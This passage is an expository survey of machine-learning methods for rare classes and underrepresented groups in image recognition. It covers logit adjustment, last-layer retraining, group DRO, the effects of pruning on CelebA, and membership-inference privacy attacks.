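The bus and tram example suggests a more direct correction. Bayes' rule says that the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

On a balanced test set, all classes are equally frequent, so the best answer is the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$. Rearranging gives $P(x \mid y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)/P(y)$. Since $P(x)$ is the same for every class, one should choose the class with the largest

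$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}.$$

A network trained in the ordinary way estimates $P(y \mid x)$ on the long-tailed mixture, and the class counts give $P(y)$. In the example, 95 of the 120 ambiguous pictures show buses, so a well-trained network should give such a picture a 79.2% probability of being a bus and 20.8% of being a tram. Dividing by the class frequencies gives $0.792/0.95 = 0.83$ for the bus and $0.208/0.05 = 4.17$ for the tram. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 17% and 83%, so the answer changes to "tram". This rule answers "tram" whenever the network gives it a probability above 5%.

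Networks produce scores called logits, $f_y(x)$, with $P(y \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{f_y(x)}$. Dividing by $P(y)$ is then the same as subtracting its logarithm from the logit, hence the name logit adjustment. Menon and colleagues propose two versions. One corrects a finished network by choosing the class with the largest

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training set. The constant $\tau$ is 1 in theory, but it helps to tune it because networks' probabilities are often inaccurate. The other version puts the correction into the training loss, which becomes

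$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau\log \pi_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x) + \tau\log \pi_{y'}}}.$$

During training, Menon and colleagues' loss raises the logit of each wrong class $y'$ relative to that of the correct class $y$ by $\log(\pi_{y'}/\pi_y)$, where $\pi$ is a class's share of the training data. Predictions then use the plain logits. On ImageNet-LT, this margin is about 5.5 when the smallest class is correct and the largest is the wrong one. It depends on both classes, whereas Cao's margin depends only on the correct one. Menon and colleagues prove that with unlimited data their loss leads to the lowest possible balanced error, which is not true of Cao's loss.

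In results from 2020, correcting a finished network cut the balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist 2018. The modified loss did slightly better, with 48.9% and 33.6%. Correcting a finished network takes almost no extra computation, and its success is good evidence that part of the trouble with rare classes is that networks predict them too seldom.

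Combining several corrections for class imbalance can lower overall accuracy, so the result needs checking. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) used logit adjustment and class-balanced sampling together on CIFAR-100-LT, along with its own augmentation method. Few-shot accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but many-shot accuracy fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell. Logit adjustment and class-balanced sampling correct for the same imbalance, so together they overcorrect.

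The derivation assumes that images of a class look alike in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a few training images cannot represent the variety a rare class has in the test set. Logit adjustment can make a network predict "tram" more often, but it can't teach the network anything new about what trams look like. Class counts may also misrepresent how biased a particular network is towards common classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) measures this bias from the network's own predictions and corrects for it. Adding this correction to six existing methods on each dataset raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist 2018.

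### Retraining only the last layer

Kang and colleagues separated the training of a network's image representation from the training of its last layer, which turns that representation into class scores. They first trained a whole network on ImageNet-LT with ordinary sampling for 90 epochs. Then they froze everything but the last layer, reset that layer, and trained it for ten epochs with class-balanced sampling. As the last row of the table above shows, few-shot accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% and overall accuracy from 44.4% to 49.5%, while many-shot accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Retraining the whole network in the second stage gave worse results in every group.

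Kang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling produced the best of the representations they compared, so they suggest that imbalance may not hurt representations at all. This matches the last column of the bird experiment, where the network had learned useful things about rare species but predicted common ones. It also fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that networks memorise individual images in the layers before the last one. Retraining the last layer can presumably use what those layers have stored about rare images without changing it.

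The last layer has a weight vector $w_j$ for each class, and after ordinary training the vectors for common classes tend to have larger norms. In 2019, Kang and colleagues used this pattern to rebalance the classes without retraining, by replacing $w_j$ with $w_j / \lVert w_j \rVert^{\tau}$. This raised accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 from 65.8% to 69.3%, with many-, medium- and few-shot classes all at about 69%. However, the method is sensitive to the optimiser and to the choice of $\tau$. Menon and colleagues found that the pattern in the norms disappears or reverses under Adam, a common optimiser. Even with the usual optimiser, full normalisation ($\tau = 1$) raised the error on iNaturalist from 38.7% to 48.1%, whereas a well-tuned $\tau$ lowered it to 34.1%.

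More elaborate methods try to transfer knowledge from common classes to rare ones. Liu and colleagues gave their network a memory that holds a typical representation of each class, and mixed information from it into the representation of each new image. On a long-tailed version of SUN, accuracy rose from 48.0% for a plain network to 58.7%. On ImageNet-LT, few-shot accuracy rose from 0.4% to 18.5%, and overall accuracy reached 35.6%. Kang's group reached 41.8% overall by retraining the last layer of a network of the same size, and found that adding the memory to their method did not improve accuracy further.

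Even after retraining, accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 27.0% for the few-shot classes and 61.5% for the many-shot classes. Improving how a model chooses among classes can't make up for the missing training images.

### Synthetic examples

Another remedy is to make new examples of rare classes. The traditional way is to interpolate between two neighbouring examples $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the same class,

$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

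Blending two examples can work for simple measurements, but blending the pixels of two bus photos produces an image that looks like a double exposure. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) instead generates artificial representations of tail images and uses them to train the last layer, which avoids having to generate realistic images. Cui and colleagues warn that noise in artificial examples can cause errors.

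Image generators can produce whole pictures, but the web data they learn from also has a long tail. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) prompted DALL-E 3 and SD-XL for a night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes on the web, and neither produced one. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 24 generators and found that the rarer a concept was in the training data, the lower its pictures scored. Generated images therefore seem most useful for classes that are rare in one dataset but common on the web.

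### How often a concept appears on the web

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. They can then classify a picture without any labelled training images by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a tiger" and choosing the best match. This is called zero-shot recognition, although the web data may include many pictures of tigers.

Counting a class's images in a web dataset is difficult because captions use many names for the same thing. Parashar and colleagues asked a language model for synonyms of each class, then searched for them in the captions of LAION, a public web dataset. A second language model removed captions about something else, such as tiger sharks or Tiger Woods for the class "tiger". They adjusted the class definitions until more than 85% of the remaining captions in a small hand-checked sample were correct.

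The resulting counts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a long tail, and models trained on LAION were more accurate on frequent classes. CLIP reaches 60–80% on ImageNet overall but less than 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. The training data of CLIP and MetaCLIP, a similar model, are private, but both models had similar trouble with rare classes.

The makers of these two models had tried to balance their data by choosing 500,000 search phrases and collecting roughly equal numbers of images for each. MetaCLIP's limit was 20,000 images per phrase, but the average was about 1,200, and more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50. A limit reduces the number of images for common phrases, but it can't supply pictures that nobody has posted, such as those of a "tailed frog".

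Udandarao and colleagues studied 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including SUN's scenes, and counted an image only if both its caption and an automatic image tagger indicated the concept. For ten CLIP models trained on four web datasets, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f.$$

If a tenfold increase in images adds ten percentage points of accuracy, going from 30% to 60% takes a thousand times as many images. Collecting more web data is therefore an inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare classes, particularly since the web datasets studied had similar distributions of concepts.

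They checked whether frequent concepts had higher accuracy because their training images resembled the test images, rather than because of frequency itself. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million and trained a new model, and frequency still predicted accuracy. It also predicted accuracy for models trained only on synthetic images and captions. These controls make it much more plausible that frequency itself matters.

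*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) finds only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and its accuracy for models trained on LAION-400M and on MetaCLIP's data. Both models did well on some tail classes. Parashar's and Udandarao's teams found a clear trend, but they plotted the average accuracy of groups of concepts with similar frequencies. The disagreement may come mostly from this averaging, which smooths out differences between individual concepts and can show a clear trend even when frequency is a poor predictor for each class.

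Classes that are rare on the web also tend to be hard for other reasons. Many are species, such as the barn spider, that a model must tell apart from similar species, so a low score may reflect that similarity as well as the small number of pictures.

Some classes are rare only under their official name. "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION as "cash machine", and using the most frequent synonym in the prompt improved accuracy. Parashar and colleagues also fetched an equal number of images per class from LAION, for example 500, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen model's representations. This resembles Kang's method of combining an ordinary representation with a balanced last layer. The classifier beat the previous best zero-shot method with 400 times less storage and 10,000 times less training time.

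### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 adapts a large pretrained model (often called a foundation model) to the dataset. *SciLT* (April 2026) compares such methods with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained models are much more accurate on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, with larger gains for tail classes than for head classes, but only slightly more accurate on iNaturalist.

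The adapted models differ little in accuracy. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (July 2025) reports gains of 1.4 points on the tail of ImageNet-LT and 0.9 on the tail of iNaturalist. On Places-LT, it reaches 53.8% on tail classes, 2.9 points above the next best method. In 2019, ordinary training reached 8.2% on these classes and Kang's normalised weights reached 31.8%, both starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

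The pretraining data of these models very probably overlap with the test classes of ImageNet-LT. Parashar and colleagues' synonym search for ImageNet's 1,000 classes returned 400 million captions from the larger version of LAION, an average of 400,000 per class before filtering. Such data probably include thousands of pictures of many classes that have five images in ImageNet-LT. A pretrained model's few-shot accuracy therefore mostly measures how well it reuses what it learned from those pictures, rather than how well it learns from five. Kang and colleagues trained their ImageNet-LT networks from scratch in 2019, so their lower scores are a cleaner test of learning from scarce data.

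The overlap may also explain the small gains on iNaturalist. Its classes are species, and web captions often don't name the exact species in a picture. *SciLT* suggests that pretraining may also help less when the new task needs finer distinctions than the pretraining data contained.

Recent detectors tested on LVIS also take class names as text, often without having been trained on LVIS's labels, which is again called zero-shot. Among earlier detectors of this kind, GLIP had an average precision of 20.8% on rare classes and 31.0% on frequent ones, and Grounding DINO had 18.1% and 32.7%. Neither was trained on LVIS's labels, so the gap can't come from LVIS's own class counts. A likely reason is that objects rare in LVIS are also rare in the data the detectors were trained on.

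The gap in accuracy between rare classes and all classes has closed for at least one recent detector. *VL-DINO* (June 2026), which draws on CLIP's knowledge of images and text, reports 41.8% on rare classes and 40.2% on all classes. These figures use "Fixed AP", a version of average precision that limits detections per class over the whole dataset instead of per image. *VL-SAM-V3* (May 2026) reaches an ordinary average precision of 47.7% over all classes on a smaller LVIS test set. Its improvements are concentrated in the less frequent classes. The two overall scores aren't directly comparable because the measures differ.

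Another common test is to train a detector on LVIS without the labels for its 337 rare classes, as *NoOVD* (March 2026) describes. *LV-OSD* (May 2026) reports that, under these conditions, Detic reaches 24.9% on the rare classes and 32.4% overall, and CORA reaches 21.1% and 25.9%. Another detector in the comparison does almost as well on rare classes (28.9%) as on frequent ones (30.6%).

The rare classes are not new to these detectors, even though their labels are left out. Detic, for instance, also trains on ImageNet pictures chosen because their classes overlap with LVIS's. Detectors built on CLIP may have learned about the rare objects from web captions. LVIS and MS COCO share their photographs, so a detector pretrained on MS COCO may have trained on some of the test images, though without labels for the rare objects in them.

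## Unequal errors between groups of people in CelebA

When the rare cases in a dataset are people, low accuracy on the tail becomes a question of fairness. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to classify people in CelebA as blond or not blond. Its false negative rate is the share of blond people it labels not blond, and its false positive rate is the share of non-blond people it labels blond.

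| | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.30% | 7.15% | 2.37% |
| False negative rate | 22.03% | 19.09% | 62.65% |
| False positive rate | 2.73% | 4.12% | 0.93% |

The low error rate for men is misleading because so few of them are blond. *HSFM* counts 180 blond men in the test set, and the published error rates imply about 7,500 men who are not blond. Answering "not blond" for every man would therefore give an error rate of 2.3%, and the trained networks did no better.

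Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem as long as the groups are split by both hair colour and gender. It is then 37.35%, the accuracy on blond men. If the groups were split by gender alone, the worst group would be women, at 92.85%.

### What pruning changes

Phones and other small devices often run compressed networks, so Hooker and colleagues tested whether compression widens gaps like these. They used magnitude pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, every 500 steps during a 10,000-step training run until 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the weights were zero. They also quantised finished networks, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Because two networks trained the same way differ by chance, they trained 30 for each setting, although the error rates for separate groups are averages over only ten.

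Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 94.73% for the full networks, 94.65% after quantisation, 94.07% with 90% of the weights gone and 93.39% with 95% gone. Only at 99% did it drop noticeably, to 90.98%. (Answering "not blond" every time would score about 87%.)

Hooker and colleagues stress that at 95% pruning, the false positive rate rose by 49.54% of its original value for men and by 6.32% for women. They conclude that compression sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve overall performance, and link the difference to the small number of blond men in the training set.

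The published error rates support a different interpretation. Multiplying each group's error rate by its size in the test set gives the approximate number of mistakes for that group.

| Group | Test images | Errors, full network | Errors, 95% pruned | Change in error rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | 113 | 122 | +5.3 points | +8% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 473 | 664 | +7.7 points | +40% |
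| Other men | 7,500 | 70 | 105 | +0.5 points | +50% |
| Other women | 9,800 | 402 | 429 | +0.3 points | +6% |

The 50% rise in the false positive rate for men is an increase from 0.93% to 1.39%, or about 35 pictures. This rate is measured on men who are not blond, who make up 41% of the training set. Errors on blond men, the rare group, count toward the false negative rate for men, not the false positive rate.

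Nearly three quarters of the roughly 260 additional errors are blond women whom the networks failed to label as blond. Total error rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes, 24.5% for men and 24.7% for women. So pruning mainly made the networks miss more blond people of both sexes. This fits the claim that compression hurts rare classes, since only 15% of the training images show blond people, but it is weak evidence that pruning especially harms blond men.

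Pruning did hurt blond men more in proportional terms. Pruned networks lost about one in seven of the blond men that full networks had recognised, and about one in ten of the blond women. Whether losses are measured as proportions or in percentage points matters a lot when the two groups start this far apart. Feldman calculated that small groups lose more percentage points when memorisation is limited. That also doesn't match these figures, perhaps because the networks recognised so few blond men to begin with.

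The difference is clearer by age. Among men who are not blond, the false positive rate doubled for older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but hardly changed for young men (0.81% to 0.86%). Older men account for nearly all of the 35 extra false positives. Pruned networks may be confusing gray hair with blond hair, though nobody has checked this.

### Pruning compared with quantisation

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, ran similar experiments on ImageNet and counted the classes that compression affected disproportionately. They subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, then tested whether the result differed between 30 full and 30 compressed networks, counting a class as affected if $p \leq 0.05$.

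| ImageNet | Accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 76.68% | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass the test by chance, so 30% pruning has almost no effect, while 90% pruning has a clear one. The 2019 paper recommends quantisation for sensitive uses because it affects far fewer classes than heavy pruning does. At equal accuracy, however, quantisation affected more classes than pruning, 119 against 68. Quantisation does better at equal size. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks a network to a quarter of its size, roughly what 70% pruning achieves, but 70% pruning affected three times as many classes as quantisation did.

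### Disagreement as an audit

Measuring error rates for blond men requires labels for hair colour and gender. Most datasets have no labels for gender or age, so Hooker and colleagues suggest looking at the images on which full and compressed networks disagree. They call these images "compression identified exemplars".

The simpler way is to take the most common answer among the 30 full networks and the most common answer among the 30 compressed ones, and pick out the image if the answers differ. The other way gives every image a score. If $b_i$ full networks and $v_i$ compressed networks choose class $i$, the score is

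$$d = \sum_i |b_i - v_i|.$$

If 28 of the full networks classify a man as blond and only 16 of the compressed ones do, the majority label is still "blond", so the first method does not flag his image, but its score is $12 + 12 = 24$. If the vote instead drops from 16 to 14, the majority label changes and the first method flags the image, though its score is only 4. The score is more useful to an auditor, who can start with the highest values and look at as many images as time allows.

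On CelebA, rare attributes were overrepresented in the selected images, which makes these images useful for auditing. At pruning levels from 30% to 90%, accuracy was only about 50% on images where pruning changed the models' majority prediction, compared with 94–95% on the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues take this as a sign that the images are hard. But with two classes, either the majority of unpruned models or the majority of pruned models must be wrong on every such image, so the way they chose the images partly explains the accuracy near 50%.

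The published counts of these images, which grow from 555 at 30% pruning to 8,754 at 99%, are also inconsistent with the accuracies. The networks at 99% got about 60% of the 8,754 images wrong, which would be over 5,000 errors, but an overall accuracy of 90.98% allows only about 1,800 errors in a test set of 20,000. The accuracies or the larger counts must refer to something else.

This kind of audit finds mislabeled and ambiguous images as well as neglected groups. For the 2019 paper, 85 people examined 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which ones the networks disagreed about. They judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the disputed images and 9% of the others. The disputed images also more often showed several objects (59% vs. 40%) and much more often required a choice between very similar classes (44% vs. 9%). A person still has to separate rare cases from bad labels, as with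 difficulty scores from a single network.

### A later study with a different measure

In 2023, Iofinova and colleagues found much less harm from pruning. They trained for longer and pruned the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker's group had removed them layer by layer. When they trained ResNet-18 to predict all forty CelebA attributes at once, average accuracy was 90.4% for the full network and 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed.

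They measured bias amplification, which asks whether a network exaggerates an association that already exists in the data. For blond hair, which is commoner among women, it is

$$\frac{\text{women labelled blond by the network}}{\text{everyone labelled blond by the network}} - \frac{\text{blond women}}{\text{all blond people}}.$$

In networks trained on all forty attributes, average bias amplification rose only slightly up to 95% pruning and more steeply after that. Networks trained on a single attribute, as Hooker's were, had high bias amplification even before pruning, and pruning hardly changed it. For big noses and gender, it was 0.11 in a single-attribute network, compared with 0.03 in one trained on all forty. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning many attributes gives a network a richer representation of faces, which very heavy pruning then destroys.

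The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. In CelebA's test set, 93.2% of blond people are women. Based on the rates in Hooker's paper, women were 94.6% of the people that full networks labelled blond, a bias amplification of 1.4 points. At 95% pruning, women's share fell to 93.2% and the amplification disappeared, even though the networks made more mistakes in all four groups. They missed more blond women and wrongly labelled more men blond, and both changes lowered women's share. Bias amplification can therefore disappear even when accuracy falls in every group, while relative error rates can make a half-point change look large.

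Together, the studies show that pruning can make errors more uneven between groups, but how much depends on the pruning and training methods. There is little evidence of a large effect on CelebA below about 90% sparsity.

Iofinova and colleagues also tried two corrections that need little computation. The first addresses networks' tendency to give the rarer answer too seldom, which pruning worsens. At 95% pruning, Hooker's networks labelled about 2,400 test images blond, when 2,660 were. The correction lowers the score needed for the answer "blond" until its frequency matches that in a validation set. This works like logit adjustment and needs no gender labels. It nearly eliminated bias amplification for networks with up to 90% of their weights removed.

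The second correction replaces the full network's least certain answers with the correct labels. The full network was already unsure about most of the images on which full and pruned networks disagree, so researchers can find many of them with a single network instead of training dozens. Doing this for the most uncertain 5% of images reduced average bias amplification by 23% in networks with 99.5% of their weights removed.

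### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, which blond men hardly affect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), requires a group label for every training image.

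The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step, it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, blond men have a loss of 2, the other three have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta = 0.1$. If the losses stayed the same and every weight changed at every step, blond men would have 29% of the total weight after one step and 69% after ten. As the network improves on blond men, their loss falls and their weight stops growing.

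The method initially did nothing for CelebA.

| Test accuracy on CelebA | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, both kinds of network fitted practically all the training images, including the blond men. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. The networks had memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise new ones. Sagawa and colleagues increased weight decay a thousandfold, so that neither kind of network could fit every training image. Some training errors were then unavoidable, and group DRO kept them from falling mainly on the blond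 men.

This result helps reconcile two views of memorisation. Strong weight decay alone made ordinary networks slightly worse on the worst group, as Feldman's theory would suggest. Combined with an objective that protects small groups, it forced the network to learn something that generalises. Bayat's group found the same benefit from discouraging memorisation.

Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant. The term is seven times as large for blond men as for women who are not blond. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of about two test images.

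### Simple balancing

A simpler approach is to show the network each group equally often. In Sagawa's comparison, which tuned every method more widely, this gave 83.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.9% for group DRO and 47.8% for ordinary training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested the simple methods more fairly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

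| Method | Group labels in training? | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Classes reduced to equal size | No | 79.9% ± 3.3 |
| Classes sampled equally often | No | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| Groups sampled equally often | Yes | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Groups reduced to equal size | Yes | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

Reducing every group to the size of the smallest leaves 1,387 images in each, or 5,548 in all, and discards 97% of the training set. Networks trained on this subset still scored within about a point of group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helps explain why so few faces were enough.

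The figure for ordinary training is 32 points above Sagawa's, with no change to the method. Sagawa's group also used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the difference probably comes from the wider search over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. Much of the improvement that papers credit to a new method may therefore come from tuning.

That tuning also needs group labels. Choosing settings by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 points for group DRO, averaged over four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues find that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training. Labeling only the validation set would save money, because in CelebA it has about an eighth as many images as the training set.

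### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that an ordinary network learns the features it needs but combines them badly. They tested this on Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training images show a bird on its typical background. A network trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the test images had plain gray backgrounds instead, the same network reached 93.7%, almost as high as one trained with balanced backgrounds, which suggests that it could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

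Their method has three steps.

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
2. Take the same number of validation images from each group. On CelebA the smallest group has 182 images, so this gives 728.
3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on these images, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the results.

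Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. It takes minutes and needs group labels only for the validation images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrains the layer on half of the validation set and chooses settings on the other half, which avoids tuning on the images that trained the layer.

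Kang's group had retrained the last layer for long-tailed classes on the original training images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining it on images the network has never trained on works much better. This is probably because the network has memorised the blond men in its training set, so their representations predict "blond" for reasons that don't apply to anyone else.

### Results up to 2026

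*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use group labels for the training images, only for the validation images, or not at all. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen methods on CelebA. The table shows a selection of them, plus Kirichenko's result.

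| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| LEIA | Validation | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| Last layer retrained on validation images | Validation | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| POTER (Jo and colleagues) | Validation | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3% | 92.6% |
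| PDE | Training and validation | 91.0% | 92.0% |

Group labels for the training images no longer seem to matter much, since methods that use group labels only for the validation images do about as well. The ranking of the top methods means very little. If the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the sample size alone, and the difference between 90.4% and 91.0% is one picture. Some of those pictures are also mislabeled, which makes the ranking even less reliable.

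Numbers from different papers are even harder to compare. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026) reports large gaps between published worst-group accuracies and those of its own versions of the same methods. It retrained only the last layer and used a different evaluation set, so the two sets of numbers may both be correct.

In Jo's comparison, switching from ordinary training to group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 41.6 points but lowers average accuracy by 2.3 points. Among 20,000 faces with CelebA's proportions, that means about 70 more blond men classified correctly and about 530 more net mistakes on everyone else. Gender helps predict hair colour in CelebA, so a network that relies on it less makes more mistakes overall. LEIA is an exception, with slightly higher average accuracy than ordinary training and 85.0% accuracy on its worst group.

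Group DRO is also fragile when labels are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of CelebA's training labels at random, its worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.9%. With 30% flipped, it was 54.8%. Much of the drop occurs because flipping 10% of the labels marks about 6,700 non-blond men as blond and leaves only about 1,250 correctly labelled blond men, so 84% of the group that the method weights most heavily is mislabelled.

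POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, tries to give such images little weight. It builds a reference set from validation images, mostly from groups that go against the correlation, such as blond men. It then calculates the cheapest way to turn the training set into the reference set, where the cost of replacing one image by another depends on how different their representations are, and both must have the same label. From this calculation, each training image $i$ gets a number $f_i$, which is high if giving the image more weight would make the change more expensive. The image's weight in training is

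$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more uneven. On average, a blond man counts 12.7 times as much as he would in ordinary training, and a man who isn't blond counts 0.35 times as much. A dark-haired man labelled blond should get a low weight because he looks unlike the blond men in the reference set.

POTER's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with 10% of the labels flipped and 78.2% with 30% flipped. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only among blond men, POTER still reached 84.8% with 60% of that group's labels wrong. However, the reference images need correct labels, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that any correction method tested on CelebA has to cope with unreliable labels.

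## Privacy: how rare examples are exposed and what protecting them costs

A network that has memorised a photograph usually responds to it differently from a network that never trained on it. An outsider can use this difference to work out whether the photograph was in the training set, which is called membership inference. If the set consists of scans of patients with some disease, knowing that a person's scan is in it reveals that they have the disease.

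The memorisation score shows how well the simplest attack works. Suppose an attacker has a photograph, knows that there is an even chance it was in the training set, and guesses "yes" if the network labels it correctly. In the earlier example, networks label an articulated bus correctly 98% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise. The attacker is then right in 98% of the cases where the bus was in the set and 90% of the cases where it was not, or 94% overall. For an ordinary bus that networks get right 100% of the time with training and 99% without, the attacker is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. In general, the success rate is

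$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{mem}}{2}.$$

Better attacks also use the network's confidence. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) uses one called the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many "shadow" networks on random halves of the data and records the gap between each network's two highest class scores for the target photograph. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the gaps from shadow networks that trained on the photograph and another to the gaps from those that did not, and checks which curve better matches the gap in the network under attack.

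Suppose the gap for a picture of an articulated bus averages 6 if the network trained on the picture and 1 if it didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A gap of 5 is then about 1,800 times as likely if the network trained on the picture. If the averages for an ordinary bus are 8.2 and 8.0, with the same standard deviation, a gap of 8.5 is only 1.08 times as likely, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

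Carlini and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 200,000 networks. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the images a network had not trained on. It then correctly flagged 1.5% of the images the network had trained on, or about 375 per network, with two or three false alarms. When they left out the 5,000 most exposed images, the attack found only 0.1% of the rest, so over 90% of its successes came from a tenth of the dataset. The exposed images were mostly atypical or mislabelled, the same kind that Feldman and Zhang had found networks memorise.

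### Removing the most exposed images

Removing the most exposed images from the training set can expose others, which is why Carlini and colleagues compare the data to the layers of an onion. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, retrained on the other 45,000 and attacked again. They expected to find about 0.1% of the remaining images, as before, but found 0.6%.

They tested four other explanations:

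- Chance variation in the exposure scores is negligible. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- The smaller training set is not the cause, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.
- The network does not simply have spare capacity to fill. If it did, adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 should have protected the others, and it didn't.
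- Duplicates are not the cause either, since the effect remained after the removal of 5,275 duplicate images.

Their explanation is that ordinary images become outliers when more extreme neighbours are removed from the training set. Suppose the set contains two images of articulated buses, one taken at night. The night image is more exposed, but training on it also helps a network recognise the other bus. Without it, the network has to memorise the other image, which is now the only one of its kind.

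To check this, Carlini and colleagues took ten images whose exposure had risen sharply and looked for the training images that had protected them. They measured exposure by the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most protective images for each target raised it by 0.22, more than half of that increase. For ten random images, removing the 25 most protective ones raised it by 0.08. This is good evidence that the effect comes from a few similar images.

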